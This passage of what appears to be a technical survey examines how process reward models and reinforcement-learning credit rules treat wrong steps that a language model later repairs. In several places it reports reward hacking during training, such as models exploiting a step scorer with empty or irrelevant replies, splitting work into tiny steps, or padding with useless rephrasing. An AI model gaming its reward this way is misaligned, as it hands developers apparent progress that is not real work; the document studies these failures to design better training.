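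*Beyond the First Error* tested whether existing PRMs penalize repaired mistakes. It collected two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one with no errors and one with errors that the model later corrected. The first two columns below give the share of each set that each of three PRMs judged correct. The other columns come from a separate test of step labels, where precision is the share of accepted steps that were right and recall is the share of right steps that the PRM accepted.

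| PRM | No errors | Corrected errors | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.634 | 0.972 | 0.768 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.936 | 0.351 | 0.512 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.523 |

All three did worse on solutions with corrected errors. Qwen's PRM had the smallest drop, but it also accepted nearly every step, including many wrong ones, which may explain the small drop better than an ability to recognize corrections. Math-Shepherd's result is more surprising because its labels come from rollouts, which should still give a step credit if the model can fix the mistake later. The models that generated the rollouts probably could rarely do so.

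The paper's remedy is to label every step, using two rules for those that follow a mistake:

- **Error propagation.** A step is incorrect if it builds on an earlier error without correcting it or starting a new approach.
- **Error cessation.** A step is correct if it fixes the earlier error or introduces a new approach that is free of errors.

In one of its examples, the task is to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. Briana ran 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, so her average speed was 1.6.

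| Step | What the model does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Sets up the problem | Correct |
| 5 | Gives Briana's speed as 0.625 | Incorrect |
| 6–7 | Ranks the runners using 0.625 | Incorrect |
| 8 | Rechecks the figures and confirms 0.625 | Incorrect |
| 9 | Notices the mistake and corrects it to 1.6 | Correct |
| 10–11 | Ranks the runners again and answers "Briana" | Correct |

First-error labelling would stop at step 5 and discard the repair. The new rules also label steps 8 and 9 differently, although both begin with the model doubting its work. A PRM trained on these labels has to learn to recognize whether a check found the mistake, which can't be determined from the wording alone.

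An AI judge that could see the correct final answer applied the rules to produce 1.7 million training samples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM reached a step-level F1 score of 0.828, with precision of 0.850 and recall of 0.806. Human annotators and o1 had labelled the 800 test solutions under the same two rules, so the test favors a PRM trained on those rules.

The gains in choosing solutions are harder to interpret. When each PRM picked one of 64 complete solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the new PRM chose a correct one 81.6% of the time and the best rival 77.8%. But this test used only the score of the last step, and the judge's label for that step depends on whether the answer is correct, so the test largely measures outcome prediction. The lead was smaller, 75.0% to 74.0%, in a search that chose among eight candidates at every step, which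 relied more on the early scores.

Labelling beyond the first error also yields more labels per solution. To separate the two effects, the paper compares this PRM with one trained on the same number of first-error labels, taken from more solutions. On MATH500 the two tied at 79.2% when choosing among 64 solutions, and the first-error PRM was slightly ahead with 16 or 32. On AIME 2024 the PRM trained under the new rules scored 23.3% and the first-error PRM 16.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30. The new labels clearly make better use of each solution, but the evidence that they also teach the PRM about repairs is weak.

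### When rollouts excuse a wrong step

Rollouts from a model that is good at repairs cause the opposite fault. The model makes a wrong step, notices it and still reaches the right answer, so the wrong step gets the label "correct". *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* corrects this before it computes the label. For every successful rollout, an AI judge decides whether a later step explicitly revises or rejects the step in question. If one does, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. The hard label becomes

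yₜ = max over k of cₖ · (1 − fₖₜ)

where cₖ is 1 if rollout k ends correctly and fₖₜ is 1 if a later part of that rollout corrects step t.

The model repaired the algebra error from the previous section nine times in ten. The value after the error was 0.72, so with eight rollouts the ordinary hard label would almost certainly be 1. The corrected label is 0 because every success depends on the repair. If dropping the guess counts as rejecting it, all 80 of opening T's successes also become failures, while D's 60 successes still count.

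Whether this removes noise or information depends on what the score is for. A tutor pointing out mistakes needs the new label, but a search meant to maximize the chance of a right answer needs the old label or, better still, the 0.72.

The change made both the labels and the PRM trained on them much better at judging whether steps are correct. With one 7-billion-parameter completer, the labels' F1 score on human-labelled steps rose from 0.521 to 0.685. A PRM trained on the corrected labels averaged 44.3 on ProcessBench, up from 30.4 before the change. Further rounds of training, in which the PRM's own prediction replaced any label that differed sharply from it, raised the average to 57.4. When choosing among eight candidate solutions, the final PRM picked a correct one 75.9% of the time on average, compared with 71.5% for the PRM trained on plain rollout labels and 75.8% for taking the most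 common answer.

Some of the original PRM's errors had causes other than forgiving repairs. In one solution, a model claims that 481 is prime, although it is 13 × 37, and ends with the wrong answer of 484. The original PRM, trained on plain rollouts, gave the claim 89 out of 100, and the corrected labels lowered this to 43. But the original PRM also gave the final answer 59. The model could no longer repair its mistake at that point, so 59 was too high even as an estimate of value.

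### Two training rules for a model that explores

In reinforcement learning, *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the credit for wrong ideas inside successful solutions. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward for successful solutions unchanged and rewards the correct opening of a failed one.

| Part of a solution | He and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
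|---|---|---|
| Wrong idea in a successful solution | Reduced credit or a penalty | Full credit |
| Sound opening of a failed solution | Penalty only if the final answer uses it | Partial credit |
| Wrong idea that a failed solution drops | No credit or penalty | Penalty, which also covers the repair |

To find the wrong ideas, He and colleagues use a second language model. In a successful solution, it looks for a step that acknowledges a mistake, often marked by a word such as "wait", then traces the mistake back to its cause and judges the steps in between. The step that acknowledges the mistake counts as correct, so that training doesn't discourage self-correction. In a failed solution, the second model compares the reasoning with the written answer and doesn't penalize any idea that the answer doesn't use.

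The penalty grows as the model gets better at a problem. If a share p of the sampled solutions is correct, a wrong idea in a correct one gets the advantage

√((1 − p)/p) − αp

The first term is the usual credit for a correct solution under GRPO with standardized rewards. He and colleagues set α to 1 and sampled eight solutions per problem. With five correct, a wrong idea still gets about +0.15, but with six correct it gets −0.17. The model can therefore explore with little penalty on hard problems, while training pushes it to be direct on easier ones.

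This schedule assumes that a model no longer needs its false starts once it usually succeeds. T is a counterexample, because the guess is why it succeeds so often. At the running example's overall success rate of 70%, the guess in a successful solution gets about −0.05, while the correct steps get +0.65.

Training may still favor T, depending on how T fails. If the model drops the guess even in its failed solutions, the guess scores 0 in those solutions and averages −0.04 overall. D's formula averages −0.22 because it receives part of the penalty whenever D fails, so training still shifts toward T. But if T fails because the model kept the guess, the guess is penalized too. Its average then falls to −0.34, and training shifts toward D.

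He and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 700 problems and raised its average over five mathematics tests from 48.1% to 50.1%. Ordinary GRPO reached 49.6% after 4,250 problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 63.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.3% for GRPO. Training still took a lot of computation, despite using fewer problems, because the evaluator had to read the solutions in several passes. When only successful solutions received the new rewards, the smaller model's score rose from 28.8% to 32.0% on AIME 2024 but fell from 22.5% to 22.3% on AIME 2025. Penalizing wrong ideas in successful solutions had mixed results on its own, and accuracy figures don't show whether the model tried fewer ideas afterward.

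Liu and colleagues observe that failed solutions often begin well. Of 3,000 incorrect responses, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average 34% of the steps came before it. On eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, a model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct opening steps of a failed attempt. The comparison favors continuation, because the model had 32 new tries from each opening and so could have had up to 1,024 tries per problem.

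Liu and colleagues' rule gives every token of a correct solution a reward of 1. In a failed solution, tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. Training then subtracts the group's average reward, so a sound opening can become more likely on a hard problem even if every sampled solution fails. Outcome rewards provide no training signal in that case. Liu and colleagues prove that in an idealized tree of reasoning H steps deep with few correct paths, outcome rewards need at least about 2^H/H samples to find a near-optimal policy, while their rule needs about H.

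This rule never penalizes a wrong idea in a solution that succeeds, but it can still remove the incentive for a necessary detour. Suppose the PRM accepts D's formula and rejects T's guess. D's average reward is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, and T's is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80. Outcome rewards would have favored T by 0.80 to 0.60, but the partial credit for D's failures erases the difference. A variant for stronger models, which never lets a sound opening's advantage fall below zero, puts D ahead.

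Models also learned to exploit the rule by splitting their work into many tiny steps, so that more text came before the first error. Liu and colleagues reduced this by not rewarding the last part of each error-free opening.

With that change, the method scored higher than GRPO on average across eight benchmarks for all three models tested (35.4% vs. 33.7%, 38.0% vs. 36.6% and 44.8% vs. 42.9%). It also raised the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 128 attempts by 2.5 to 6.6 percentage points, which is good evidence that the models kept a wider range of approaches than under GRPO. However, two of the models were base models and the third ran with extended reasoning turned off, so the experiments provide little evidence about long solutions in which a model makes a mistake and later fixes it.

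## Score each step by the progress it makes

Value and correctness scores apply to a whole prefix, while a progress score measures how much a single step changes one of these scores. Suppose a solution's score falls from 0.5 to 0.3 when the model tries a wrong idea, then rises to 0.8 when the model replaces it. The wrong idea gets −0.2 and the replacement gets +0.5, for a total of +0.3, the same as for a solution that goes directly from 0.5 to 0.8. A training method that adds up these changes doesn't penalize the detour, but one that treats each change separately does.

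### Potential-based shaping

The theory comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A developer chooses any function Φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, the developer then adds this amount to the ordinary reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1. The training method multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay. For a language model, s is the prefix before a step and s′ is the prefix after it. Φ can be any function of the prefix alone, such as a PRM's score or an estimated value.

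To see why this is safe, follow a response through its prefixes s₀, s₁, …, s_T, where s₀ is the prompt and s_T is the finished response. The discounted total of the added rewards is

Σₜ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added at the end of one step and subtracted at the start of the next, so these terms cancel. If Φ(s_T) = 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the prompt, so shaping changes the total by the same amount for every response to that prompt, and the best way of responding does not change.

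The same argument works from any point in the middle of a response. After a prefix s, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s) whatever the model writes next. Shaping therefore subtracts Φ(s) from both the action value Q(s, a) and the value V(s), so their difference, the advantage, doesn't change. With unlimited data, training would update the model the same way with or without shaping, so a good potential helps only because real training has limited data.

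Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several learning algorithms, shaping is equivalent to using Φ as the learner's initial estimates of the action values. A potential is then a first guess that experience can correct. In the running example, the judge who reads only the text reversed the signs of both advantages when training used its scores as values. If training used the same scores as a potential instead, they would do no lasting harm. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, rely on this when they learn potentials for simulated robots from the judgments of a small, error-prone model. They argue that the model's mistakes can slow learning but not worsen the policy that training aims for.

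The potential must be set to zero at the end of every response. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this must also happen when a step limit cuts an episode short, as when a language model's response hits the token limit. If a response starts at a potential of 0.5 and is cut off at 0.8 without this reset, its progress rewards add up to +0.3, while those of a finished response with the same start add up to −0.5. The model could then get more reward by writing responses that look promising but never finish.

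The guarantee also doesn't cover how fast a model learns. Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the ideal potential, the value under the best policy, to train an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid. When the agent's initial estimates were all −1 or all 1, it still hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, to test several methods that preserve the best policy. None did better than the plain exploration bonus they were meant to make safe. Rewards are also rare when a long response is scored only at the end, so the same difficulty could arise there.

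Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any added reward other than potential-based shaping may change the best policy unless the developer assumes more about the task. Forbes and colleagues show that other added rewards can be safe in a particular task. Their method uses estimated values to adjust a bonus whenever it would change which action is best, so its protection depends on those estimates, whereas potential-based shaping preserves the best policy even if Φ is wrong.

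### Five rules applied to the same detour

A developer can easily lose the cancellation by combining step scores another way. Suppose γ is 1, and a scorer gives a detour the potentials 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, and a direct solution 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. Both solutions then end, which brings their potential to 0.

| Rule | Detour | Direct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | −0.2 + 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.5 | 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.5 |
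| Sum of the scores after the start | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 |
| Lowest score before the end | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gains only | 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Gains beyond the best score so far | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 |

The −0.8 in the first row does not penalize finishing, because the outcome reward arrives at the same moment. The last step nets +0.2 if the answer is correct and −0.8 if it is incorrect.

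Summing the scores penalizes the detour by 0.4. It also rewards padding, because every extra step with a positive score raises the total. One more step at 0.8 would bring the detour's total to 1.9, well above the direct solution's.

Rewarding only gains has the opposite fault. The detour earns 0.2 more than the direct solution because the model is rewarded for recovering from a drop it caused. A model that dipped to 0.3 and recovered ten times would collect 0.5 each time. In a well-known case from 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle toward a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting the shaping reward repeatedly. Course slides from Brown University (2024) offer the rule of thumb that the added rewards around any loop should sum to zero. A response can't return to an earlier prefix, because its text only grows, but its score can rise and fall repeatedly.

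Under the last rule, a dip doesn't change the total reward, which is always the highest score minus the starting score. But the model keeps the credit for a peak even if the solution later goes wrong. A solution that climbs to 0.9 and ends at 0.2 gets 0.4, more than either solution in the table. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about one-time bonuses for reaching a milestone, which avoid rewarding the same milestone repeatedly but can still change which behavior the reward favors.

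### The dispute over the lowest score

Researchers have long used the lowest step score to rank finished solutions, on the reasoning that one bad step can ruin an answer. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, brought the same rule into training. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. They replace this sum with the lowest score still to come. If w is the worst of n steps and rₜ is the PRM's score for step t, the credit for step t is

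- min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w
- 0 if t > w

Their main argument is that a model can raise the sum of its step scores by writing more of the steps that the PRM scores highly. In one of their training examples, a solution began with three steps of general thinking, which scored well, and continued with calculations that scored badly. Training on the sum made the thinking more likely and the calculations less likely, so the model learned to discuss problems without solving them. Using the lowest step score instead doesn't create this incentive, because adding steps can't raise it.

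The experiments support the argument against sums. They used a PRM trained on the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the lowest score instead, process rewards alone raised the average to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for checked answers alone, and needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy.

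Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%, but nearly all the gain came from one test, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four tests, all three versions averaged between 45% and 46%. Process rewards alone also failed eventually, because from step 270 on the model exploited the PRM with empty or irrelevant replies such as "Happy Birthday."

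These results count against adding up a PRM's scores, but not against adding up the changes in score from one step to the next. Increases and decreases cancel in that sum, and a step that leaves the score unchanged adds nothing. Cheng and colleagues did not test adding up the changes.

Basing credit on the lowest step score penalizes detours. If a response tries a wrong idea and then repairs it, every step that led up to the wrong idea gets that idea's score as its credit, and the repair gets 0. Cheng and colleagues justify this by noting that the earlier steps led the model to the worst one and that the later steps don't affect the minimum. But the later steps may decide whether the answer is right.

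In *Step-GRPO* (AAAI-26), Li, Wang and colleagues object that the minimum may put too much weight on detours. They instead score a response with a weighted average of its step scores. The weights favor high-scoring steps and early steps, and the result shrinks as the number of steps grows. For the two solutions in the table, their formula gives about 0.43 for the detour and 0.47 for the direct solution, a much smaller gap than between the minimum scores of 0.3 and 0.5. A detour that takes many steps can still lower the score a lot, since a ten-step solution scores about 39% lower than a two-step solution with the same weighted average.

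On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this reward beat the minimum, the mean and the maximum on accuracy, PRM score and length. This only partly supports the complaint about detours because, unlike the other three, the winning reward also favored short responses, which may explain part of its lead. The maximum doesn't penalize any detours, yet it hardly improved accuracy, so a reward that ignores bad steps completely seems to teach the model very little.

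### Paying for new highs

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use gains beyond the best score so far. Their method, SWAP, trains reasoning models to write less without losing accuracy. It measures progress without rollouts or a PRM. After each chunk of reasoning, it computes ℓₖ, the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the known correct answer. The progress reward for chunk k is

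Δₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − the highest earlier ℓ)

The starting value ℓ₀ is computed from the prompt alone. If ℓ falls while the model pursues a wrong idea and then recovers, the model earns nothing until it becomes more confident of the correct answer than at any earlier point. SWAP applies these rewards only to responses that end correctly, so a response that raises ℓ but ends incorrectly earns nothing for the increase.

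A second part of SWAP is less favorable to detours. When a response is longer than the median correct response to the same prompt, SWAP divides a length penalty among its chunks. Each chunk's share is proportional to exp(−gₖ/τ), where gₖ is the change in ℓ since the previous chunk and τ controls how unequal the shares are. If ℓ falls by 0.2 in one chunk and rises by 0.5 in the next, and τ is 1, the first chunk receives about twice as much of the penalty as the second. Training credits each chunk with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards, so the first chunk's penalty also reduces the credit for every chunk before it.

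On six tests of mathematics, science and coding, SWAP shortened the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 56.3% and raised its average accuracy from about 42% to 46.5%. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote half as much, and its accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.5%. Much of what these models write is therefore unnecessary. The figures don't show whether the reasoning that SWAP removed included useful detours, or how much the running best contributed.

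### Progress measured by a different model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed measuring progress by the change in another model's chance of success. They call this other model the prover. It is a completer that the developer deliberately chooses to differ from the base model, the one in training. The reward for step a after prefix s is

Q_π(s, a) + α · A_μ(s, a)

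where π is the base model, μ is the prover and α sets how much the prover counts. The first term is the base model's own chance of success after the step. The second is the change that the step makes to the prover's chance.

The base model isn't useful as its own prover. If its advantages are exact, adding them changes the size of the training update but not its direction. Kazemnejad and colleagues use the model's own advantages, and by this reasoning their method helps because it estimates those advantages with less noise.

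A prover that is too weak fails from almost every prefix, and one that is too strong succeeds from almost every prefix, even after a useless step. In both cases, a step barely changes the prover's chance of success, so its advantage is near zero. In a toy task where the model had to produce a hidden five-token sequence, training improved only with provers of intermediate strength.

Best-of-K provers show the effect in numbers. Such a prover lets the base model write K solutions and succeeds if any of them is correct. If the base model's chance is Q, the prover's chance is

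1 − (1 − Q)^K

The table shows this formula's results for openings D and T on the original problem and on a much harder one, where each succeeds a twentieth as often.

| K | D and T | Gap | D and T on the harder problem | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 and 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.030 and 0.040 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.974 and 0.998 | 0.024 | 0.115 and 0.151 | 0.036 |
| 32 | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.623 and 0.729 | 0.106 |

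Every increase in K shrinks the gap between D and T on the original problem, but K = 32 makes the gap more than ten times as large on the harder one. A best-of-K prover therefore directs training toward problems that the base model seldom solves. It never reverses the order of two steps from the same prefix, because the formula rises with Q, so T always scores higher than D. It also needs no second model, since a developer can apply the formula to the base model's estimated values.

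The reward must use the prover's advantage (how much a step changes the prover's chance of success), not its value (the chance itself). When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the value, the model learned to open every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". That step achieves nothing, but a capable prover can still succeed after it, so it earned a reward. The model then said there are 104,005 ways to choose a committee of 4 from 25 people, when there are 12,650. Rewarding the advantage would have given the rephrasing a score near zero.

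The method worked well with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on competition-style mathematics. Beam search with the combined reward was over 8% more accurate than writing complete solutions and picking the best with a trained reward model, and it was 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient. In a test with the smallest model, the best-of-4 prover did better than the best-of-2 and best-of-32 provers. In reinforcement learning, the combined reward raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards alone and needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. It also helped the 2-billion-parameter model solve problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

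Setlur and colleagues credit the search gains to exploration. Ranking prefixes by value can keep a step that lowers a strong prefix's chance of success by 0.05 and discard one that raises a weaker prefix's chance by 0.20. Adding progress makes the search more likely to keep the second. But the expected change in an exact value is always zero, so a recent rise doesn't predict another one. The progress term may also help by correcting scoring errors. In one of their tests, the combined reward predicted the final outcome better than the learned value did, especially at early steps. Nothing computed from the prefix could predict the outcome better than an exact value, so the progress term must have been making up for errors in the learned value.

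### A repaired dip can still cost the model

The prover's advantage is the change in its chance of success, which is a function of the prefix. The method therefore looks like potential-based shaping with Φ equal to that chance. Whether it has the same guarantee as potential-based shaping depends on which changes count toward a step's credit.

Suppose training credited each step with its own prover advantage plus all the later ones. Once the response is finished, the prover's chance is the outcome R, so the changes would cancel as before and the advantages from prefix s onward would add up to R − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) doesn't depend on what the model writes next, the prover would have no effect on which steps training favors.

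The update in *Rewarding Progress* credits a step with Q_π(s, a) plus α times that step's own prover advantage, leaving out the advantages of later steps. Suppose the prover's chance of success follows the two paths used earlier, 0.5, 0.3, 0.8 for the detour and 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 for the direct solution. The wrong idea then gets −0.2α from the prover term, and the first step of the direct solution gets +0.2α. The repair earns +0.5α, but none of that is credited to the wrong idea. The update therefore penalizes the wrong idea by 0.4α compared with the first step of the direct path, even though the model later repairs it.

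Whether this matters depends on the size of α. For search, Setlur and colleagues set α to 0.5 for the two smaller models and 0.2 for the largest, so the penalty would be 0.20 or 0.08, and a large enough lead in value could still outweigh it. For reinforcement learning, the best settings were 5 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 3 for the 9-billion-parameter one, which would make the penalty 2.0 or 1.2. No benefit to the final answer could outweigh that, because two chances of success can't differ by more than 1.

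A prover that is poor at repairs can make training favor the worse opening. For example, the weaker completer from the discussion of value succeeds 50% of the time from D and 20% of the time from T, so as a prover it gives them advantages of +0.15 and −0.15. At α = 0.5, the combined rewards are 0.675 for D and 0.725 for T, so T, the better opening, still scores higher. At α = 3, they are 1.05 and 0.35, and training pushes the model toward D. This matters because the best prover in the reinforcement-learning experiments was the original 2-billion-parameter model, which soon became weaker than the models it was scoring.

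Setlur and colleagues offer a theorem about which provers help. It gives a lower bound on the improvement from one small update, which grows with the variance of the prover's advantages and shrinks when they disagree with the base model's. D and T show that the bound can't be right as derived. With α = 1, the variance is 0.0225 and the average product of the two models' advantages is −0.015. The sum is positive, so the theorem predicts an improvement. But the combined rewards are 0.75 for D and 0.65 for T, so the update favors D and the success rate falls. The proof reverses a sign partway through. For a small update at one prefix, the change in the success rate is instead proportional to

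E[A_π²] + α · E[A_π · A_μ]

which is 0.010 − 0.015 here. A prover therefore has to agree with the base model, on average, about which steps are better, and telling steps apart strongly is not enough. Best-of-K provers always meet this condition because they keep the base model's order.

The experiments give little evidence of how often the penalty does harm. Each line of a solution counted as a step, and responses in reinforcement learning were limited to 512 tokens, which leaves a model little room to pursue a wrong idea and recover.

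Discounting can bring back part of the penalty even when training counts every later change. Suppose a developer rewards the plain change Φ(s′) − Φ(s) but discounts later rewards by γ per token. If the score drops by d and recovers n tokens later, the two changes leave a net penalty of

d(1 − γⁿ)

With γ = 0.99 and a repair 100 tokens later, 63% of the drop remains as a penalty. Including γ in the shaping reward, as the original formula does, removes this penalty. But Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that, for a positive potential, the formula then gives a negative reward to any gain smaller than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. At γ = 0.9 and Φ(s) = 0.8, a step has to raise the potential by about 0.09 to avoid a penalty. The shaping rewards still add up correctly, but a learner that relies on immediate rewards will avoid slow progress.

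A short credit horizon has a similar effect. If training credits a step with only the next h changes and γ is 1, those changes add up to Φ after the h steps minus Φ before them. A step that lowers Φ therefore gets a penalty unless the model makes up the loss within those h steps. The prover term in *Rewarding Progress* is the case h = 1. Extending the horizon to the end of the response restores the guarantee, but the credit for a step then becomes the final outcome minus the current potential. That credit has all the noise of an outcome reward, which developers hoped to avoid by scoring steps.

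## Wait for the finished response

The simplest way to avoid punishing a detour is to score only the finished response. Nobody then has to decide what T's guess is worth when the model writes it. Responses that open with T receive an average reward of 0.80 and those that open with D receive 0.60, so training on these rewards shifts the model toward T.

Waiting also leaves the model no step-level scorer to exploit. The models that Cheng and colleagues trained eventually exploited theirs by giving empty replies. Even exact step scores can mislead. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* constructs a problem in which the step rewards are exact action values, yet the policy that maximizes them scores at least 1/3 of a point below the best possible result on a scale from 0 to 1.

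### One score for every token

Outcome-only training with GRPO gives every token of a response the same credit. In the usual form of the method, the credit for response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model writes four solutions to the problem in the running example and three are correct. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

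| Response | What the model does | Reward | Credit for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens with T, drops the guess and solves the problem | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | Opens with D and solves the problem | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | Opens with D, rechecks a correct sum for a page, then solves the problem | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | Opens with D, reasons soundly, then miscopies the last number | 0 | −1.73 |

The page of useless checking in response 3 gets as much credit as the steps that solved the problem. In response 4, every sound step gets the full penalty for a mistake on the last line, including the same formula that received +0.58 in responses 2 and 3.

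These mistakes cancel over many groups. After the model writes step a at prefix s, its average reward is Q(s, a), so in a large group the average credit for that step, before the division by the standard deviation, is Q(s, a) − V(x), where V(x) is the value of the prompt. V(x) is the same whichever step the model takes, so the average credits of two alternative steps differ by as much as their action values. T's guess gets an average credit of 0.80 − 0.70 = +0.10 and D's formula gets −0.10. These are their true advantages, so training rewards the necessary detour even though nobody has identified it.

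Waiting for the finished response makes the credit for each step noisy. A useless sentence has an advantage of zero, but at a success rate of 70% it gets about +0.65 when the response succeeds and −1.53 when it fails. Separating T from D by two standard errors takes about 40 responses from each opening. For two steps with success rates near 70% that differ by only one percentage point, it would take about 17,000 from each. Most steps probably matter no more than that, judging by the measurements of Kazemnejad and colleagues. Outcome rewards alone also don't train the model to stop wandering uselessly, because the credit for it averages zero.

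### DeepSeek's experience

The best-known evidence for waiting comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model. DeepSeek first used GRPO to train a version called R1-Zero, with equally weighted rewards for a correct final answer and for following the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it learned to review its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek didn't directly reward either habit. At one stage of training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reflections. A reward that penalized every abandoned idea would have discouraged these habits.

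DeepSeek also tried process rewards and gives three reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labeling doesn't scale.
- Models learn to exploit a PRM, and retraining it takes computation and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, and it cautions that its own failures don't prove the approach can't work.

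The third reason applies to any learned scorer, so DeepSeek used no neural reward models on reasoning tasks, either for reasoning steps or for outcomes. It needed them for open-ended requests, where no rule can check the answer, but used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use led to reward hacking. Waiting for the finished response therefore keeps the model in training from exploiting a step scorer, but it can still exploit any model that judges the finished response.

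The method also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. Early on, DeepSeek tried general models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, but they did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and their longer responses became repetitive. A 7-billion-parameter model already specialized in mathematics did improve, reaching 22.3% on AIME 2024.

### When every attempt fails

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* reports a longer list of failed process rewards. Its experiments trained three Qwen models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, on two kinds of artificial puzzle. In one, the model works out the price of a dish from a chain of price comparisons. In the other, it decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of if-then rules. About half the puzzles lack a necessary fact or contain an altered one, and in those the model should decline to draw the conclusion.

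The researchers divided the reasoning into steps by sentence, by line and by explicit tags. They either gave the outcome reward only to the answer tokens and process rewards to the reasoning, or used weighted mixtures of the two. They scored each step using an AI judge, rules that compared intermediate values with the correct ones, or the model's uncertainty. None of these designs gave a useful training signal for any model on either kind of puzzle, and even the plausible ones suited only one kind.

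This is weaker support for waiting than it first appears, because the paper gives no figures for these attempts and ordinary outcome-only GRPO mostly failed too. On the price puzzles, GRPO taught all three models to answer "Unknown" every time, which is correct only for the unsolvable half. When all five sampled responses to a puzzle fail, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

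The paper's remedy, ANCHOR, adds a correct worked solution to each group. If the five sampled responses score 0 and the worked solution scores 1, the solution gets an advantage of +2.24 and each failed response gets −0.45. The 1.7-billion-parameter model then solved 99.3% of the price puzzles, while the other two solved 60.6% and 65.7%.

Each worked solution follows every dead end in the puzzle before taking the path to the answer, and training gives the dead ends the same credit as the rest of the solution. This suits a task in which the model must sometimes establish that no path exists. It also shows that a model can learn well from credit assigned to the whole response, even though that credit doesn't separate the detours from the direct route.

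### How much information an outcome score loses

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that, under certain assumptions, the loss from scoring a whole response once instead of scoring each step is modest, even though a single score seems to contain far less information.

Their learner receives n finished responses that someone has already collected, each with only its total reward R. The total is the sum of a true reward for each of H steps, and the learner has a list of N candidate functions for that step reward, one of which is correct. It picks the candidate r̂ that minimizes

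Σ (r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H) − R)²

over the data, then uses r̂ as though someone had labeled every step. When the learner uses r̂ to estimate the average reward of a new policy π, the error is, with high probability and up to constants, at most

H^(3/2) · √(C · log N / n)

C measures how well the data cover π. It is the largest ratio, over all states and steps, of how often π takes a step in a state to how often the data contain that step in that state.

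The result is surprising because a candidate can fit all the totals and still be wrong about the parts, for example by overrating every opening by 0.3 and underrating every ending by 0.3. The proof relies on different openings leading to the same state. If the errors differed between routes through that state, some combinations of opening and ending would fit badly, and the learner would detect this. If the errors are the same for every route, they also cancel for the new policy. The learner therefore needs more data than it would with true step rewards, but only by a factor that grows as a power of H.

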